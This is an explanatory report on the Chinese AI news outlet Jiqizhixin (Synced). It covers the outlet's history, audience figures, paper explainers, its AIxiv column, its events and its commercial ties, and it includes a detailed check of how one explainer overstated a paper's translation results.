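# Jiqizhixin: its readers and its role among Chinese AI researchers, engineers and companies

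## What Jiqizhixin is and who reads it

Jiqizhixin (机器之心) is a Chinese-language news outlet that covers artificial intelligence, especially machine learning research. It publishes on its own website and on WeChat, an app made by the Chinese internet company Tencent, which most people in China use for messages, news and much else. English speakers usually call the outlet Synced, and sometimes Machine Heart. Marbridge Consulting's *AI and Tech News Platform 'Synced' Completes RMB 7-digit Funding* (2017) gives the literal meaning of the Chinese name as "Mind of the Machine". The last character, 心, can mean either heart or mind.

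Beijing Jiqizhixin Technology Co., Ltd. publishes Jiqizhixin. Preqin's investor database entry, *Beijing Jiqizhixin Technology Co., Ltd*, describes a media and information business that also provides consulting and event management, and lists Legend Star, Comet Labs and 5Y Capital as investors. The AI company 4Paradigm reportedly bought a stake in 2017. The outlet had a small staff, at least in its first years. FemTech Health's directory entry, *Jiqi Zhixin Company*, gives a headcount of 11 to 50, and the latest event it lists is a March 2019 funding round.

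### When it began

Sources disagree about the founding date by more than a year. Wizikey's *Synced*, a page in a media directory for public-relations staff, reproduces an old profile in which the company dated its founding to March 2014 and called itself the first Chinese media company to focus on cutting-edge technology. Preqin also gives 2014. ChinaTalk, an English-language newsletter about China and technology, gives 2015 in *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, as does AI Ecosystem's undated directory entry, *Jiqi Zhixin Companies*. FemTech Health gives the exact date as 1 November 2015.

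Jiqizhixin must have started publishing before that day, because a blog reposted its work a month earlier, on 29 September 2015. The repost was a Chinese translation of *Artificial intelligence easily taken for granted misconceptions* (Gomes, 2015), an interview for the American engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In it, Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, discussed popular misunderstandings of deep learning. The blog credits the translation to a WeChat account with the handle "almosthuman2014". The year in the handle fits a start in 2014, though it is weak evidence by itself.

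The outlet most likely began in 2014, and the 2015 dates record a later step, such as company registration or a first investment. This is a guess, because none of the three sources for 2015 explains its date. Preqin dates the company itself to 2014, which is some evidence against the registration explanation.

The third date, 2017, is when Synced Review, the outlet's English-language website, was founded, according to Synced's *About Us* page. The site's early posts are consistent with that date. A listing that includes Synced's *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* covers many events from March 2017, including the opening of a national deep learning laboratory at Baidu and a Google conference in San Francisco that Synced attended as a media guest. The posts include both short notes on research papers and news of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The English site therefore brought Chinese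 industry news to readers abroad, while the Chinese outlet had been bringing foreign material, such as the LeCun interview, to Chinese readers. Synced reports that it ranked among the top 40 publications on the TechMeme AI Leaderboard in 2020, but its standing abroad doesn't show how many people read Jiqizhixin in Chinese.

### Official Accounts, and what lies outside them

Most of Jiqizhixin's work reaches people through an Official Account, a publisher's channel inside WeChat. ChinaTalk compares the system to Substack, the newsletter service. Anyone can open an Official Account. Subscribers see new articles in a feed inside the same app they use for messaging, and can forward them to friends or group chats with little need to visit the publisher's own website. ChinaTalk describes this kind of reading and sharing as a daily habit for WeChat users.

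A Chinese engineer has good reason to follow AI news on WeChat. A researcher writing in Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, said most Chinese people get their news there. When the researcher's team gathered the most influential Chinese investigative reports on AI from 2019 to 2023, it took all 23 from WeChat. Companies and government bodies also publish through Official Accounts, so an engineer who subscribes to a few can read a company's announcement and a news outlet's account of it in one feed.

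Investors also put money into these accounts while Jiqizhixin was growing. Columbia Journalism Review cited a count by the research firm WeMedia, which found that 33 teams of Chinese content creators raised over $15 million in 2016. A specialist publication could therefore attract investors with a WeChat channel as its main product. Publishing on WeChat also had drawbacks, according to the same article, because the authorities had ended anonymous registration on social media and could censor WeChat as easily as print.

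ChinaTalk notes that comments on Official Accounts are often restricted, so a reader who doubts an article or wants more context usually has to go elsewhere. The obvious place is Zhihu, a question-and-answer site similar to Quora, where many engineers and researchers write. It has explanations and complaints from the people who built a model, which news articles rarely include. ChinaTalk considers Zhihu worse than it was in the 2010s but still useful, and drew heavily on posts by Moonshot AI's own engineers for its story on Kimi, the Beijing company's chatbot.

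Two other sites have narrower uses. Developers use CSDN, a forum that dates from 1999, for technical questions and resources. Xiaohongshu, known abroad as Rednote and mostly thought of as a lifestyle app, also has a busy academic and technical side where professors, investors and anonymous insiders post observations and rumours. ChinaTalk finds it useful for gauging the mood but warns that it is unreliable. A practitioner can easily use all of these in a week, reading the news on Jiqizhixin and the arguments about it on the forums, so Jiqizhixin is seldom anyone's only source.

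### Beside AI Era and QbitAI

Jiqizhixin has two close rivals on WeChat, AI Era (新智元) and QbitAI (量子位). ChinaTalk recommends all three as accounts to follow for headlines. For original business reporting, it recommends other outlets, such as 36Kr, which it compares to TechCrunch.

Yang Jing, then a researcher at the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, founded AI Era, also in 2015. ChinaTalk describes its feed as a mix of repackaged stories from Western technology media, accessible explanations of new research and pieces for enthusiasts, with little original reporting. ChinaTalk describes QbitAI as a startup with relatively accessible coverage that includes popular trends. It says Jiqizhixin covers machine learning research "much more closely than more generalist tech publications" and hosts its own directory of models.

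This comparison is only with generalist technology publications, not with AI Era and QbitAI, which also specialise in AI. The three descriptions suggest that Jiqizhixin is the most technical of the three, which is probably right, but ChinaTalk does not rank them. Its sample articles don't show which is most technical either. The two from Jiqizhixin are product news, one about Amazon's cloud service adding the Chinese models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 and the other about the launch of Tongyi DeepResearch, an AI research agent. The sample that explains a scientific paper, the one in *Nature* on the DeepSeek-R1 model, comes from AI Era.

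Jiqizhixin's own website offers better evidence of its technical depth. It has a collection of 65 articles in which analysts explain recent advances and classic papers. Jiqizhixin says these analysts include laboratory researchers and people with master's degrees and doctorates from leading universities. A smaller collection previews NeurIPS, one of the main yearly conferences on machine learning. Few general technology news desks would attempt articles like these.

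### How many readers, and which

A publication's reach is how many people it gets to and who they are. Three measures of reach are easy to confuse. Subscriber counts include some people who have not opened an article in years. Reads per article count how often readers open a particular article, including readers who got it from a friend and never subscribed. Site visits count arrivals at a website, and one person can make several in a day. A high number on one measure doesn't reliably indicate whether the other two are high or low.

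The published figures for Jiqizhixin are few, and most are old.

| Date | What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2016 | WeChat subscribers | over 140,000 | company profile, copied by Wizikey |
| Spring 2016 | average daily visits | 22,000 | same profile |
| Spring 2016 | daily page views on other platforms, including Baidu and Toutiao | 30,000 | same profile |
| undated | users "on various platforms" | 500,000 | AI Ecosystem |
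| undated | "approx readership" | 102,967 | Wizikey's own estimate |

The 2016 figures are the only ones with both a date and a stated measure, but they come from the company's description of itself to outsiders and are a little ambiguous. The profile lists the 22,000 daily visits between the WeChat subscribers and the 30,000 page views from "other" platforms, which suggests that the visits were to the WeChat channel and not to the website. If so, there was about one visit a day for every six or seven subscribers. That would be a fairly attentive audience, though someone who opened three articles may have been counted three times. The 22,000 and the 30,000 can't be added together because visits and page views are different measures.

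The page views also reflect readers whom a subscriber count misses, because Jiqizhixin supplied articles to Tencent, Baidu and the news app Toutiao, where people came across its work without subscribing. Toutiao named it the best specialist outlet of 2015, by the company's account, and the technology site Huxiu put it among its top ten content providers for the same year.

Jiqizhixin's audience has very likely grown since 2016, but the reported figures of 140,000 that year and 500,000 later can't show by how much. The larger figure is undated, and because it is a total across platforms, it may count the same person on both WeChat and Zhihu. Wizikey's estimate of 102,967 is even less useful. The directory gives no method and lists the outlet under the United States, so the estimate may cover only the English site.

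There seems to be no reliable audience figure from 2025 or 2026 for the outlet on WeChat, Zhihu or X, so its current size isn't publicly known. The company must know much more than it has published. Synced once released SyncedLeg, a tool its interns had built in a two-day internal hackathon. It matched a body of text with traffic data to find influential keywords, so its makers must have had traffic data and an interest in which words attract readers.

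Evidence about who the readers are is just as thin. The company's old profile listed executives of large Chinese technology companies, scholars, investors, industry practitioners, students and technology enthusiasts as people who had praised the outlet, but it didn't give each group's share of the readership. There is no sign of a later breakdown by occupation, so it is unclear whether, for example, engineers outnumber students.

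The company's services give indirect clues about its readers. Marbridge Consulting reported in 2017 that some of the content was educational and meant for AI enthusiasts, and that the company also helped with recruitment and matched startups with investors. The recruitment service suggests that some readers are looking for jobs. Researchers also pay attention to Jiqizhixin, since they submit their work to it. Its AIxiv column for academic and technical pieces has published more than 2,000 items, according to a notice reposted by the programming site 17golang. This evidence makes it fairly safe to say that engineers, researchers and students read Jiqizhixin, but it doesn't show in what proportions.

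### Why it became a standard source

ChinaTalk, a well-informed outside observer, calls Jiqizhixin a leading source of information on emerging technology in China. The flow of submissions from laboratories is consistent with that view. Nobody appears to have surveyed Chinese practitioners about where they get their news, so any explanation of the outlet's standing has to start from its reputation.

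One common explanation for Jiqizhixin's popularity is that it started early. This may help explain why it is large, but not why a reader would prefer it to AI Era, which is also large and also started in 2015. Jiqizhixin was translating interviews about deep learning by September 2015 and, if the company's figure is right, had over 140,000 subscribers by the following spring. People tend to keep their subscriptions, so a head start on WeChat should last.

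Technical detail is the best-supported explanation for why readers came to Jiqizhixin. The evidence includes ChinaTalk's comparison with generalist publications, the articles by trained analysts, and the willingness of research groups to submit their work. It also suits the audience, since an engineer deciding whether to try a new method needs to know how it works. However, there is no evidence from the readers themselves that they came for this reason.

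The claim that Jiqizhixin offers fast coverage in Chinese is the weakest of the three. Most new machine learning research appears in English, and a quick, competent account in Chinese saves time even for readers with good English. The LeCun translation shows that Jiqizhixin was providing this service in 2015, but not how quickly, because the repost doesn't say when the translation was made. AI Era's repackaged Western stories also meet much the same need. Someone could test the claim by comparing how many hours each outlet took to cover fifty well-known papers, but no such comparison seems to exist.

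## Paper explainers and interviews with researchers

Jiqizhixin publishes four main kinds of article about research, which look much alike in a WeChat feed. In a staff explainer, a writer at the outlet reads a paper and explains its methods and findings to practitioners. A translation or summary presents in Chinese something first published abroad, such as the 2015 LeCun interview. A contributed article comes from the people whose work it describes. In an interview, a journalist questions a researcher or an executive. The kind of article affects who chose the subject and whether anyone independent looked at the claims.

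The line under the headline usually shows which kind of article it is. Jiqizhixin commonly marks staff articles 机器之心报道 ("Jiqizhixin reports") and translations 机器之心编译 ("compiled by Jiqizhixin"). It tends to use 机器之心发布 ("released by Jiqizhixin") for material that a company or research team supplied. Contributed research articles often also open with a note introducing the authors.

These signs can be easy to miss when other sites copy the articles. In 17golang's copies of contributed pieces, the standing notice refers only to "this site", and only the email addresses for submissions show that the pieces came from Jiqizhixin.

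### From submission to publication in the AIxiv column

In the AIxiv column's notice, which 17golang copied in mid-2024, Jiqizhixin gives two staff email addresses and invites researchers with excellent work to submit an article or get in touch about coverage. Researchers who submit an article write it themselves, but a journalist may write the article for those who ask for coverage, so an article's presence in the column doesn't prove that the researchers wrote it.

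Jiqizhixin presumably rejects some submissions and edits those it accepts, but it doesn't seem to have published its selection criteria, its rejection rate or any rule about checking articles against the papers they cover. The notice doesn't mention peer review either.

The published article opens with the notice, then usually introduces the researchers, and then explains the work. The 17golang copies include pieces by or about a doctoral student at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the United States, a third-year undergraduate at Wuhan University, and engineers in China who work on OpenSearch, a search engine project that Amazon's cloud business started. The column thus runs company engineers' articles about their own software under the same notice as students' articles about their research.

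These introductions tell readers who has an interest in the work, but they also advertise the researchers. One mentions that the author's supervisor is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. Another mentions a scholarship from Apple. In a piece by a Fudan University group on image and video editing, the introduction is followed by a sentence that could have come from an abstract, which says that "this article" proposes a unified framework for editing tasks. Readers of that piece get something close to a Chinese version of the paper.

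Jiqizhixin's figure of more than 2,000 pieces is the same in two copies of the notice, one on 17golang from about December 2024 and the other from roughly six months earlier. New pieces kept appearing in between, so the figure was not being updated. It shows that the column is large, but it doesn't give a reliable rate of publication.

### The analyst team

Jiqizhixin has also had people outside the research groups explain papers. Its analyst team wrote about classic papers as well as new ones. The AIxiv column differs because it takes submissions from research groups, few of which would submit a ten-year-old paper.

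Jiqizhixin lists only seven articles in the team's NeurIPS collection, and five each in those for AAAI, a general AI conference, and CVPR, the main computer vision conference. The AAAI collection opens with a joke about a supervisor who, in a lift, recommends the conference because its papers are only six pages long, so one idea can make two papers. The writer adds that the supervisor's paper has still not appeared. The joke is aimed at people who have had to publish papers themselves, which suggests that the analysts wrote for their peers.

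The page has no date, but it can't be older than late 2018, when the conference changed its abbreviation from NIPS to NeurIPS. The conference pieces and the 65 articles in the main collection total at most 82, since some may appear in two collections. The AIxiv column has carried more than twenty times as many. The comparison is rough, because the two totals may cover different years and leave out ordinary staff explainers, but it suggests that independent analysis by specialists was always a small part of what Jiqizhixin published about papers.

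Researchers who offer to explain their own work save the newsroom a great deal of labour, because it can't read every new paper. ICLR, another of the main machine learning conferences, received about 19,000 submissions for 2026 and accepted 28% of them, or more than 5,000 papers, according to a summary of Jiqizhixin's awards report on the Machine Heart page of BestHub, a site that condenses articles into English.

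### XBridge: an explainer beside its paper

XBridge is a method for adding languages to a large language model. Bu and Feng (2026), in *Language on Demand, Knowledge at Core*, start from the fact that many models reason well in English but do badly in languages such as Bengali and Swahili. Translation models have the opposite strengths. They cover many languages but can't reason much. XBridge puts a language model in the middle of a translation model:

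1. The translation model's encoder turns a question in, for example, Swahili into a numerical representation of its meaning.
2. A small neural network converts that representation into a form that the language model can use, and the language model works out an answer in English.
3. A second small network passes the language model's internal representation of the answer to the translation model's decoder, which writes it in Swahili.

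The third step is the hard part because the two models split text into tokens (words or parts of words) differently, so their sequences don't line up. Bu and Feng use optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two distributions so that the total difference between matched parts is as small as possible. Here the difference between two tokens depends on the angle between their representations, and one token can be partly matched to several others. Training adjusts only the two small networks and the part of the decoder that reads the language model's output, leaving the language model unchanged.

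BestHub has an English version of Jiqizhixin's explainer, Machine Heart's *Enabling Unseen Language QA Without Training LLMs*. BestHub dates it 25 April 2026, at least three weeks after the paper appeared, so readers probably did not come to Jiqizhixin for speed in this case. The site lists an eight-minute reading time, but its text takes two or three minutes to read, which suggests that it cut a lot. It also omits the original byline. The English version is a fair guide to the explainer's argument, but a number or caveat missing from it may well have been in the Chinese.

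The article explains the method well. Its account of the three-part design, the reason for using optimal transport and the order of the training stages matches the paper, and an engineer could use it to decide whether XBridge was worth a closer look. It also mentions a demonstration system trained on 50 languages, while the models in the paper's main experiments were trained on ten. That detail probably came from the research team or its project page, which is consistent with a contributed article but doesn't prove that it was one.

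Machine Heart's account of the results is less accurate. It says XBridge brings language models up to or beyond the quality of dedicated translation models in low-resource languages such as Bengali and Swahili. Bu and Feng write only that it "approaches" that quality. Their BLEU scores for LLaMA3-8B, one of the four language models they tested, show the difference. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and higher is better. NLLB is the translation model that XBridge uses.

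| Translation | NLLB alone | LLaMA3-8B alone | LLaMA3-8B with XBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali to English | 37.78 | 29.83 | 37.09 |
| English to Bengali | 32.83 | 13.18 | 28.42 |
| Swahili to English | 42.66 | 35.87 | 44.73 |
| English to Swahili | 36.28 | 19.31 | 34.68 |
| Japanese to English | 29.60 | 27.71 | 27.63 |
| English to Japanese | 19.07 | 25.40 | 20.12 |

XBridge more than doubled the model's score for writing Bengali. But in Bengali and Swahili, the two low-resource languages in the table, it beat NLLB only when translating from Swahili into English. Across all four language models and both translation directions, XBridge beat NLLB in three of 16 comparisons for these two languages, all from Swahili into English.

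The results in the last row are worse for XBridge. Three of the four models, including LLaMA3-8B, wrote better Japanese without it. Aya-23-8B had the largest drop, with its score for translating English into Japanese falling by about a third, from 29.34 to 19.14. This is probably because the translation model, NLLB, writes the final text. With XBridge, all four models scored between 18.66 and 20.12, close to the 19.07 that NLLB gets alone, so a language model that was already good at Japanese is limited by NLLB's weaker Japanese.

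The Machine Heart version doesn't mention the loss. It describes high-resource results as preserved or improved, but this refers to mathematics and summarization, not translation. It also calls switching between output languages "lossless", which is too strong, since Bu and Feng found that performance was "largely stable" when the output language changed.

The paper compares XBridge with four other approaches, but BestHub's text names none of them. One trains the language model directly on many languages, and another, the obvious low-effort alternative, translates the question into English and the answer back. The other two, MindMerger and LayAlign, add a multilingual encoder to the language model but no decoder. XBridge mostly does better than these two at translating into English, but with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it effectively tied with MindMerger, averaging 34.69 to MindMerger's 34.71. An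 engineer who needs answers only in English might therefore choose MindMerger, the simpler system.

Bu and Feng also say that XBridge still performs unevenly across languages, which they attribute to the combined influence of the translation model and the language model. The English version omits this limit. BestHub's text ends with the prospect of a cheap way to add languages but doesn't indicate the cost. Bu and Feng ran their experiments on eight Nvidia H800 chips, which is modest for a laboratory but not for a hobbyist.

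### Interviews

An interviewer can ask about things a paper leaves out, such as why an experiment failed or whether a result will hold up. The easiest interviews to find are on Synced Review, Jiqizhixin's English site, and most of those with a clear date are from the late 2010s. They are only indirect evidence about Jiqizhixin's Chinese interviews, but they show the company's access to researchers.

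Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, talked to Synced about trying to understand how the brain learns, and explained why he thought unsupervised learning was the future of AI. In unsupervised learning, a system finds patterns in data that people haven't labelled. His prediction has held up fairly well, since large language models do most of their early learning from unlabelled text. Synced also interviewed Bengio at a conference in Beijing about recent research and the state of the field.

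Some of the interviews came in series. For the Lunar New Year of 2019, Synced asked AI experts to look back on 2018 and ahead to the coming year. The guests included Quoc Le of Google Brain and Matt Zeiler, the chief executive of the image recognition company Clarifai. The series also included a well-known critic of deep learning, the field's main approach: Gary Marcus, who was the last guest. At NeurIPS 2018, Synced put three questions to each of forty researchers and experts. This format is a good way to survey opinion in the field, but it leaves little room to follow up on weak answers.

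Synced's interviewers may often have asked gentle questions. Synced introduced interviews with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and at least three other guests in the same words, as a chance to share insights about "the current development and future trends" of AI, a topic so broad that a guest could say almost anything. The interviewers may have asked harder questions than these introductions suggest.

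Jiqizhixin also gives its readers interviews that other people conducted. In April 2026 it covered a 150-minute conversation between Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, and the American podcaster Lex Fridman. According to BestHub's summary on its Machine Heart page, Huang argued that generative AI is turning data centres from warehouses for storing data into factories that produce tokens, and described a four-stage "Agent Scaling Law" behind the change. Although this coverage looks like an interview, it is a summary of foreign material, in which Jiqizhixin selected from Huang's answers to Fridman's questions. Nvidia sells the chips these data centres use, so an interviewer would have good reason to ask Huang who will pay for all the tokens, but a writer working from a recording can only point out that question.

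### When authors describe their own work

Researchers who contribute articles have an incentive to promote their own work. A popular explainer can bring them citations, users for their code and job offers, even if it doesn't clearly explain where the method fails. They also choose whether to submit, so readers are unlikely to see a contributed article about a disappointing result.

The usual reply is that authors know their work best, which is true but only a partial answer. An outsider could easily misunderstand why XBridge needs optimal transport, for example, and a confident mistake about the method would harm readers more than an author's slight enthusiasm. Jiqizhixin's authorship notes also let readers allow for that enthusiasm.

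A second, weaker reply is that readers can check the paper. The XBridge explainer links to the paper and the code, and one table is enough to correct the claim about translation quality. But many people read an explainer to avoid reading the paper, and readers who already suspect an exaggeration are the most likely to follow the link. Copies of an explainer can also omit the authorship notes, as the copy on BestHub omitted the byline.

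The exaggeration about XBridge may have come from the researchers, a Jiqizhixin editor or BestHub. The case suggests that having a staff writer write the article instead of the researchers wouldn't be enough to prevent it. Bu and Feng themselves describe performance in high-resource languages as "comparable" to that of the original models, despite the fall in Aya's Japanese score, and a journalist who worked from their summary would repeat the claim in good faith. An editor could guard against this by reading the tables and asking about the worst row, whether the article was contributed or written by staff.

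Comparisons between laboratories are harder to get from contributors. Jiqizhixin's April 2026 article on the technical report for DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese language model, compared DeepSeek's work with that of Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi. According to the summary on the Machine Heart page, the two laboratories share an attention mechanism and an optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training, but handle long texts differently. Neither laboratory has much reason to write such a comparison itself, but an engineer choosing between the two models would probably learn more from it than from two separate announcements.

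## Conferences, events and commercial ties

Jiqizhixin reports on conferences and also runs its own events. An organiser decides who speaks and for how long, and often which companies can recruit there, while a reporter only chooses which talks to cover. Synced put its three questions to forty researchers while reporting on NeurIPS 2018. It ran a conference for Tencent in Stockholm in July 2018, and Jiqizhixin held a NeurIPS meetup in China in 2021.

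### The 2021 NeurIPS MeetUp China

NeurIPS meetups are local events for people who can't easily travel to the conference. They began in 2019 with 75 meetups in 35 countries, and 48 were held in 2020, all online because of the pandemic (Khan, Walker-Hannon and colleagues, 2021, *Hosting a NeurIPS 2021 Meetup*). Local hosts plan and run the meetups, but must first send NeurIPS a proposal.

NeurIPS's *Call for Meetups* (2020) listed four criteria for proposals: what the hosts would do for their community, the hosts' experience, the content and the schedule. Selected meetups became an official part of NeurIPS. Official hosts could see all the conference content in real time, so Heidelberg AI's *Official NeurIPS Meetups* (2021), which announced four events in Germany, promised at least one streamed talk a day.

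Jiqizhixin's meetup took place on 11 December 2021. On its event page, *2021 NeurIPS MeetUp China*, the outlet wrote that it had held the meetup jointly with NeurIPS and that this was the only NeurIPS event in China. Given how the other meetups worked, "jointly" probably means that NeurIPS approved Jiqizhixin's proposal, not that the conference's organisers helped choose the speakers. NeurIPS planned to put the approved meetups on a public map, which readers could use to check whether this was the only one in China.

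The programme ran from nine in the morning to half past five. Most of it was about research:

- Ten researchers each had 20 minutes to present a paper. Six of them worked for companies, including Ant Group, Microsoft, Baidu and eBay.
- Five more senior speakers had half an hour each. One was Zhu Jun, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, who spoke about training generative models efficiently and stably.
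- Over lunch, three young academics talked about life after a doctorate. One was Yang Zhilin, then an assistant professor at Tsinghua and co-founder of a startup called Recurrent AI, who later founded Moonshot AI.
- The last hour was for posters and company recruitment.

Vice-presidents of two companies that sell AI hardware gave half-hour talks. Liu Jun of Inspur, a server maker, spoke about his company's work on large models. According to Liu's biography on the event page, Inspur's AI servers had led the Chinese market for five years running. Jin Ying of Huawei spoke about CANN, the software layer for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Unlike a NeurIPS paper, a vice-president's talk about the company's products doesn't have to pass review. The talks may still have been useful, since an engineer considering Ascend chips needs to know about CANN.

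Jiqizhixin wrote that the meetup helped companies promote their research, build a technical brand and recruit skilled people. It didn't say whether Huawei, Inspur or anyone else paid to take part. In 2020 NeurIPS had a separate form for organisations that wanted to sponsor a meetup without running it, so sponsorship was a normal part of the scheme, though this meetup may not have had any.

The outlet also reported more than 20,000 online participants. This is the organiser's own figure, and it isn't clear which event it describes. The sentence is worded as if people had already signed up and taken part, but it is part of a general description that Jiqizhixin could have written beforehand using an earlier year's total. It also isn't clear what counts as taking part. Someone who watched the stream for a minute may count as much as someone who stayed for the posters, so the figure can't be compared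 with the outlet's subscriber numbers.

### Tencent's conference in Stockholm

The Tencent Academic and Industrial Conference took place in Stockholm on 14 July 2018. ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, met there the same week, which meant that many of the researchers a company would want to meet were already in the city. Synced announced on its website that it was organising the Tencent conference, where the company's seven core business groups would present their views on AI alongside invited academics and people from industry, to an audience that would include young professionals.

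The NeurIPS meetup was built around papers from an independent conference, while the Stockholm event carried Tencent's name and gave the company's business groups much of the program. In Stockholm, Synced was working for a company it also reported on. It presumably charged for the work, though the announcement doesn't mention a fee.

Synced disclosed the connection by putting the label "[Tencent X Synced]" in the headline and stating its role in the text. But it published the announcement in the same listing as its news, where someone skimming the headlines could easily mistake it for an ordinary conference report.

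### NeurIPS and WAIC in 2025 and 2026

The meetup and the Stockholm conference both took place several years ago, so they don't show how often Jiqizhixin runs events now. The 2026 NeurIPS conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, and NeurIPS (2026) has added official satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris. None of the three is in China, so a Chinese event about NeurIPS papers would still have an obvious audience. It is uncertain whether Jiqizhixin has held one in either of the last two years.

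Companies still want to meet researchers at conferences. In *ICML 2026现场直击* (2026), a report from that year's ICML in Seoul, the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone describes large Chinese technology companies competing for talent at their exhibition stands, over dinner and on a cruise boat. A publication read by many machine learning researchers can offer these companies a cheaper way to meet them.

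WAIC, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, is much more of a trade fair than NeurIPS, and it is growing. The Shanghai Municipal Government announced over 800 companies and more than 40 large AI models in *WAIC 2025 to showcase global AI innovation in Shanghai* (2025). In its *WAIC 2026* (2026), it counted more than 1,100 companies, over 3,000 exhibits and 300 products never shown before. No newsroom could examine more than a small part of this, and a small specialist one has to leave out nearly all of it.

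WAIC has also started to resemble a research conference. China Daily's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role in the global AI* (2026) describes a new academic meeting on 18 July 2026, chaired by the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. It accepted 57 of 282 submissions, or about 20%, after double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Outlets like Jiqizhixin can therefore cover research papers from WAIC as well as products.

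It is harder to establish what Jiqizhixin itself did at WAIC in these two years, as a reporter or an organiser. Lin (2026), in *7.17 WAIC首夜，一线AI从业者真话局*, announced that its rival QbitAI would send a reporting team to the conference and hold its own discussion in Shanghai on the opening night. All five listed guests were founders or senior managers of AI companies. QbitAI's example shows that an outlet can combine the two roles at WAIC, but it is not evidence that Jiqizhixin did so.

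Jiqizhixin has one earlier connection with the conference. Its founder and chief executive, Zhao Yunfeng, had a four-minute slot to help present a report on open-source AI at a WAIC session on the subject, apparently in 2020. A Shanghai city official, Zhang Ying, was due to present the YunFan Award, a WAIC prize, at the same session. Zhao's place on the programme doesn't show that Jiqizhixin had a formal role in the award, such as founding, judging or funding it, and no such role has been confirmed.

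### How the company gets its money

Jiqizhixin has received money from both investors and clients, but the evidence about its investors is better.

The best-documented investment in Jiqizhixin came from 4Paradigm, a Beijing company that applies machine learning to finance and telecommunications. In August 2017, Marbridge Consulting relayed a report that 4Paradigm had bought a stake. It cited an investment database that described the deal as a strategic investment of between one and ten million yuan, or roughly $150,000 to $1.5 million at the time. Under an accompanying partnership, 4Paradigm was to provide technical support and help Jiqizhixin create a new content product. The two companies also planned to serve AI developers together and produce more technical articles.

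An earlier round in 2017 may matter more. In February, Marbridge Consulting reported that Toutiao, which already carried Jiqizhixin's articles, had led an investment in the outlet. Toutiao's owner, ByteDance, has since become one of China's main developers of AI models, so any Chinese AI publication has to cover it. It is unclear how large a stake either investor bought or whether they still own it.

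The evidence about income is patchier, and most of it is old:

| Possible source of income | Evidence | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Synced organised Tencent's 2018 conference, and Jiqizhixin promoted the 2021 meetup to companies | who paid, and how much |
| Recruitment | Marbridge Consulting listed it as a service in 2017, and the 2021 meetup had time set aside for it | the fees, and whether the service continues |
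| Matching startups with investors, and help with international partnerships | Marbridge Consulting listed both in 2017 | the clients, and whether the services continue |
| Consulting | Preqin's description of the company | the clients |
| Memberships | none established | whether Jiqizhixin sells them |
| Paid articles | none established | whether companies pay for any articles |

A company or research team can supply an article without paying, so the label "released by Jiqizhixin" is not evidence that an article was paid for.

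Events are probably an important source of income for Jiqizhixin, judging by its competitors. The website for Leiphone's two-day conference in Shenzhen in December 2026, *第九届GAIR全球人工智能与机器人峰会*, lists full tickets at 999 yuan (about $140) and a contact for business partnerships. Professors and doctoral students from leading universities can apply for a separate academic pass, which suggests that Leiphone wants them to attend.

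QbitAI holds its own annual conference in Beijing on 9 December. In *报名从速｜来MEET2027！与AI前沿实践者一起驭见未来* (2026), it promises to announce a ranking of the year's AI companies, products and people there, and says the conference usually draws over a thousand people in person and a million online. Outlets that give away their articles on WeChat have to earn money elsewhere, and conferences are an obvious way to do so. But outsiders can't tell what share of Jiqizhixin's income comes from conferences without seeing its accounts.

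### Conflicts of interest

A news outlet has a financial reason not to offend a company that owns part of it, hires it to run a conference or recruits through it. This is a conflict of interest even if no writer acts on it. Jiqizhixin's known ties to companies vary considerably in strength.

Jiqizhixin's tie to Tencent is probably the most complicated, because Tencent was behind the Stockholm conference, develops AI models that Jiqizhixin covers, and owns WeChat, the outlet's main channel. Because of WeChat, Jiqizhixin would depend on Tencent even if it had never organised anything for the company. Toutiao was also both an investor and a distributor. 4Paradigm's stake appears to have been small, but the plan to develop content together brought an investor unusually close to editorial work. The only established connection with Huawei and Inspur is that their executives spoke at the meetup,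 and any organiser of a Chinese AI event might have invited them because people wanted to hear them.

None of this shows that Jiqizhixin's coverage is biased. The outlet also has a reason to resist pressure. Engineers who try a method after reading about it will find out if the article was wrong, and companies have little use for a publication engineers no longer trust. That reason is weaker for decisions readers never see, such as dropping or softening a story about an investor's failed product.

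Someone could test for bias by comparing Jiqizhixin's coverage of 4Paradigm before and after August 2017 with its coverage of a similar company that had no stake in Jiqizhixin. If only the coverage of 4Paradigm increased or became more favorable, that would be some evidence of influence, though not conclusive, because a partnership also gives journalists better access and more to write about. Articles critical of 4Paradigm after the deal would be evidence against bias.

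Readers can allow for a commercial tie only if they know about it. Synced disclosed its work for Tencent in the conference announcement, and Jiqizhixin's event page for the meetup told readers what companies stood to gain. Disclosure would be more useful in ordinary news stories, such as a line in an article on 4Paradigm noting that the company owns part of the outlet. It isn't established whether Jiqizhixin adds such lines, has a rule about covering its investors and clients, or has ever replied to concerns about them.

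## How its choices shape what readers hear about frontier AI

Chinese readers have long heard more about Western AI than Western readers have about Chinese AI. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for the newsletter ChinAI, wrote in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (2019) that Chinese outlets translate and analyse big developments from abroad "within a day or two". His examples were a report on malicious uses of AI, an opinion piece by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and any breakthrough at OpenAI or DeepMind. He named Jiqizhixin, AI Era and Leiphone among the outlets he drew on for his own translations. In a passage quoted in The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence*, he added that "the reverse is not true", meaning that Chinese research doesn't reach English readers in the same way.

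Ding's account is better evidence of fast coverage than Jiqizhixin's LeCun translation, but he was describing Chinese outlets as a group and didn't time any one of them. The account is also seven years old, and the gap has since narrowed for major models. Fortune (2026), the American business magazine, covered DeepSeek's V4 on the day of its release, 24 April 2026, and quoted the technical report. The gap may have lasted longer for Chinese essays and commentary, which rarely come with an English version.

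### Selection, framing and effect

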